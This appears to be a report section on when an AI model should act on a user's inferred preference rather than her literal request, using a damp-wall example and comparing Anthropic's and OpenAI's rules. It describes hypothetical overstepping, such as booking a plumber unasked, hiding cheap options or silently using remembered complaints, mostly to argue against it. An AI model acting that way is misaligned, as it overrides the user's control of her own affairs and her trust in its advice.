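The assistant can act on its inference, tell her what it has inferred and wait for a reply, or do as she asked and mention its doubt. Suppose the inference is that she would want a plumber. If this is right, the plumber is worth 10 to her. If it is wrong, perhaps because she would rather live with the damp than involve the neighbour, a plumber's visit costs her 10 and a dehumidifier is worth 4. Reading and answering a message costs her 1. If the assistant orders the dehumidifier and adds a line about leaks, suppose she notices the line and acts on it half the time when the inference is right. Ignoring the price of the dehumidifier, the results are:

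| | Inference right | Inference wrong | Average at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book the plumber | 10 | −10 | 6.0 |
| Tell her and wait | 9 | 3 | 7.8 |
| Order the dehumidifier and state the doubt | 5 | 4 | 4.8 |

With these numbers, telling her is best if the assistant's confidence is between 20 and 93 per cent. Below 20 per cent, a line expressing doubt is enough, and above 93 per cent, booking the plumber scores highest.

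The upper limit depends on how easily she can undo the action. If she could cancel the plumber as easily as answering a message, a wrong booking would also leave her with 3, and booking first would be the better choice by this calculation whenever the assistant was more than about 17 per cent confident. But cancelling helps only if she finds out about the visit before the plumber knocks on the neighbour's door.

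Stating a doubt works well when the assistant is only making a list, because she can read the line about leaks before she spends anything. But if the assistant can pay and puts the warning in the fourth paragraph of an order confirmation, she may not see it until the dehumidifier arrives. That assistant should wait for her answer before it orders. It shouldn't take silence as approval, because participants in the choice-blindness experiments readily let mistakes pass.

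At 95 per cent confidence, booking a plumber without telling her comes out best in the table. Many people would object even if the assistant turned out to be right. In the calculation, her answer counts only as information, which becomes less valuable as the assistant grows more confident. But the flat is hers, so she also has a claim to decide what happens to it.

An assistant that follows the preference it infers instead of the request can be accused of paternalism, of overriding a competent adult for her own good. John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) gives a test for cases that involve a false belief. If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, Mill thinks a bystander may seize him without really infringing his liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If harm is possible but not certain, the bystander should only warn him, since only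 he can judge whether the crossing is worth the risk.

The leak is uncertain and there is plenty of time to warn her, so by Mill's standard the assistant should only warn her. But if the assistant controlled her plumbing and a pipe burst while she was on a plane, it would be justified in shutting off the water, because she would almost certainly want this, she couldn't answer, and she could turn the water back on when she got home.

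An assistant can be paternalistic without booking anything, for example by leaving the cheapest dehumidifiers off its list because it thinks she shouldn't buy one, or by describing them so negatively that she gives up. This is worse than open disagreement, because she can't argue with a judgement she doesn't know about. If it happened often, she would also have to wonder whether each answer was what she asked for or what the assistant thought was good for her.

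An assistant may also be too confident in the preference it infers. In experiments by Morris and colleagues, observers who saw all of a person's choices still judged what had mattered to that person less accurately than the person did. An assistant that serves millions of people could make the same wrong inference about everyone who has an unusual reason for their request.

However, an assistant can avoid paternalism without taking every request literally. Selling the woman a machine without telling her that it won't mend her wall doesn't treat her as an intelligent adult. Telling her about leaks gives her more control over the outcome, as long as she can still say no. She may prefer a few months of damp to a quarrel, and if the buyer hears about the leak, the assistant has no good reason to keep arguing.

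### When asking why is intrusive

Telling her that the wall may have a leak is easier than telling her that she seems to be avoiding her neighbour. The assistant might be wrong about the neighbour, and she might not be able to tell. Even if it is right, she asked for help with a wall and may reasonably feel that her motives are none of its business. A librarian or doctor who asks why is usually bound by professional confidentiality, but an assistant run by a shop may store her answer and use it to sell her things.

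Someone who objects to probing can therefore accept that hidden reasons matter and still want the assistant to leave them alone. The value of a question depends partly on what the answer would reveal about her. These questions would all help the assistant, but they ask for very different things:

- Does the patch stay wet in dry weather?
- Is there a date by which you need it dry?
- Is there anyone you would rather not involve in a repair?
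- Why don't you want to call a plumber?

Her answer about the weather would reveal only something about the wall, while her answer about the date would reveal a plan. The question about other people lets her state a limit without explaining it. Only the question about plumbers asks her to explain herself, and it is also the one people are least able to answer accurately. The assistant should start with the least revealing question that could change what it does, and make clear that she needn't answer.

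An assistant can often accommodate a hidden reason without asking about it. For example, it might list several ways to get a leak fixed, including one in which the managing agent deals with everyone else in the building. The user can choose that option without saying or even knowing why she prefers it. This also works for users with different private reasons, because the assistant doesn't have to guess which reason applies.

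The problem is harder when the assistant remembers past conversations. Suppose the woman complained about the neighbour six months ago, while asking for help with a letter. The assistant could now connect the two conversations and infer her hidden reason. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum holds that privacy depends on whether information moves according to the norms of the setting where someone shared it. The woman shared her complaint to get a letter written, and may not expect it to affect advice about damp.

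If the assistant uses the old complaint without mentioning it, it spares her an awkward exchange, but she can't correct it if she and her neighbour have since made up. If it mentions the complaint, she can correct it, but she may feel that someone has been keeping a record of what she says. Offering the managing agent as an ordinary option is a reasonable compromise, because it does little harm if the inference is out of date. Adding "the client does not get on with her neighbour" to an email to the plumber would be much worse, because it would tell a stranger her secret and could set off the quarrel.

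### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

AI companies have had to turn these arguments into rules. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), published in January, describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Its lead authors, Askell and Carlsmith, ask Claude to attend to five things when somebody gives it a task:

1. **Immediate desires**, which Claude should interpret "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several options.
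2. **Final goals**, the motives behind the request. If Claude is fixing one bug in a program and notices others, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them.
3. **Background desiderata**, standards that the user might not think to mention even when describing those goals, such as staying in the same programming language.
4. **Autonomy**, the user's right to decide matters within her own life. Claude can object to the way she wants something done, but should then respect her wishes.
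5. **Wellbeing**, including her long-term flourishing, without being paternalistic.

Background desiderata are close to what this report calls tacit goals. The advice about bugs also applies to the wall example. Claude would find the woman a dehumidifier and tell her she may have a leak, but it would not book a plumber for her. Askell and Carlsmith warn Claude against making too many assumptions about what users "really" want, and tell it to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. They also consider it a fault to ask more questions than a simple task needs.

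OpenAI revised its published rules, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that addresses the woman's case almost directly. The passage warns against both a model that follows instructions only literally and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think longer. Under this rule, an assistant can use informed preferences to choose what to raise with her, but must not treat its prediction of what she would decide as a decision she has already made or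 as permission to act.

OpenAI's earlier Model Spec (2025) was less clear on this point. It told models to ask clarifying questions as appropriate, and gave the example of an assistant that deletes every file when a user asks it to clean up the desktop. But it also said that models should typically ignore inapplicable instructions, including any they suspected were mistaken. Taken alone, that could have let an assistant drop the woman's request. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update in August 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises.

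The two companies' rules would often produce the same reply, but they differ on when the assistant should check with the user. The woman's request for a cheap, good dehumidifier is unambiguous, so Claude has no reason to question it under Anthropic's rule about clarification, but it does have a reason to mention leaks because Anthropic also wants it to consider her final goals. By Mowshowitz's account, OpenAI's models should check with a user whenever they expect that she might not endorse her request on reflection. This applies to the woman even though her request is clear, so OpenAI's rule would probably lead to more questions.

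They also differ in how much they leave to judgement. Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, and asks Claude to weigh a user's wellbeing alongside her wishes. OpenAI gives each rule a level of authority that determines who can override it. A model may set aside a *guideline*, the weakest kind of rule, based on what it infers from context. In the 2025 version's example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly accepted some swearing. But a user has to override a *user-level* rule explicitly. Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 revision moved the rule on controlling side effects to this level. The woman could therefore tell an OpenAI agent to go ahead without worrying about side effects, but the agent should not infer that permission from her impatience to get the wall dry.

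Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new part of the Model Spec on how conversations and memories should inform a model's view of what people want. In Mowshowitz's summary, the model should adjust to what it knows about the user without overgeneralising, overriding the details of a request or revealing private information. Where possible, it should use what it knows silently or naturally. This suits a known preference for short answers, but if the model silently used the woman's old complaint about the neighbour, she would have no way of knowing that its advice rested on something she said six months ago.

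Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as the documents describe. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted fewer false claims than GPT-5.1 in the tests by Chen and colleagues, but both models came out before the current documents, so the result can't show which company's rules work better.
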